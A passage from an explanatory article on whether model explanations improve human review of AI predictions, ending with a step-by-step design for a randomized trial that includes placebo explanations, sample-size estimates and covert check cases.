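| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also know when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation can't easily replace a reviewer's own ability to judge the answer.

The argument about the task seems the most convincing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed their strange apartment around this weakness. The same information that helped them find a fault in the whole model made participants worse at correcting one prediction. People also found the asthma rule by reading a model before using it. It therefore makes sense to give explanations to developers and auditors who are looking for faults. Reviewers of single cases may be better off with a warning when a case is unusual, and with the model's workings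 hidden until they ask for them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest.

### Designing a trial of a review process

A hospital or lender that plans to rely on human review can test whether explanations improve it:

1. Collect cases with known answers that played no part in training. Include mistakes the model really makes, and analyse any planted ones separately.
2. Assign reviewers at random to work without AI, with predictions alone, or with predictions and explanations.
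3. Give a fourth group predictions with false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to make them, by shuffling the features and their scores without telling the clinicians. If false explanations work as well as real ones, the benefit doesn't come from their content.
4. Record $a$, $r$, the time taken and whether the final decision was right, since a reviewer may reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.
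5. Decide before the trial which comparison matters most and how large a gain would justify the cost.

To show what explanations add, a study needs a separate group that sees only the predictions, but this group is easy to leave out. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a preregistered experiment with physicians that included this group, a group without AI, and two groups that saw longer forms of reasoning.

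The number of wrong outputs usually limits what a trial can show. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in $r$ from 40% to 55%, each group needs to judge about 170 wrong outputs, if the judgements are independent. With a model that is right 90% of the time, that would take about 1,700 random cases per group, so it is more practical to include extra mistakes and weight the results by how often mistakes really occur. But reviewers may become more suspicious if they see mistakes unusually often, which would make $r$ look higher than it will be in practice.

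Judgements by the same reviewer also tend to be alike. If each reviewer judges 20 wrong outputs and those judgements have a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 2.9 times as many judgements, or about 25 reviewers per group. A study with three analysts can't show how other analysts would perform, no matter how many payments the three review.

Reviewers may also pay less attention after months with a system that is usually right. The hospital can check for this by occasionally adding cases with known answers to the reviewers' normal work without telling them which ones, including some where the system's prediction is wrong. It can then correct any bad decision before it reaches a patient.
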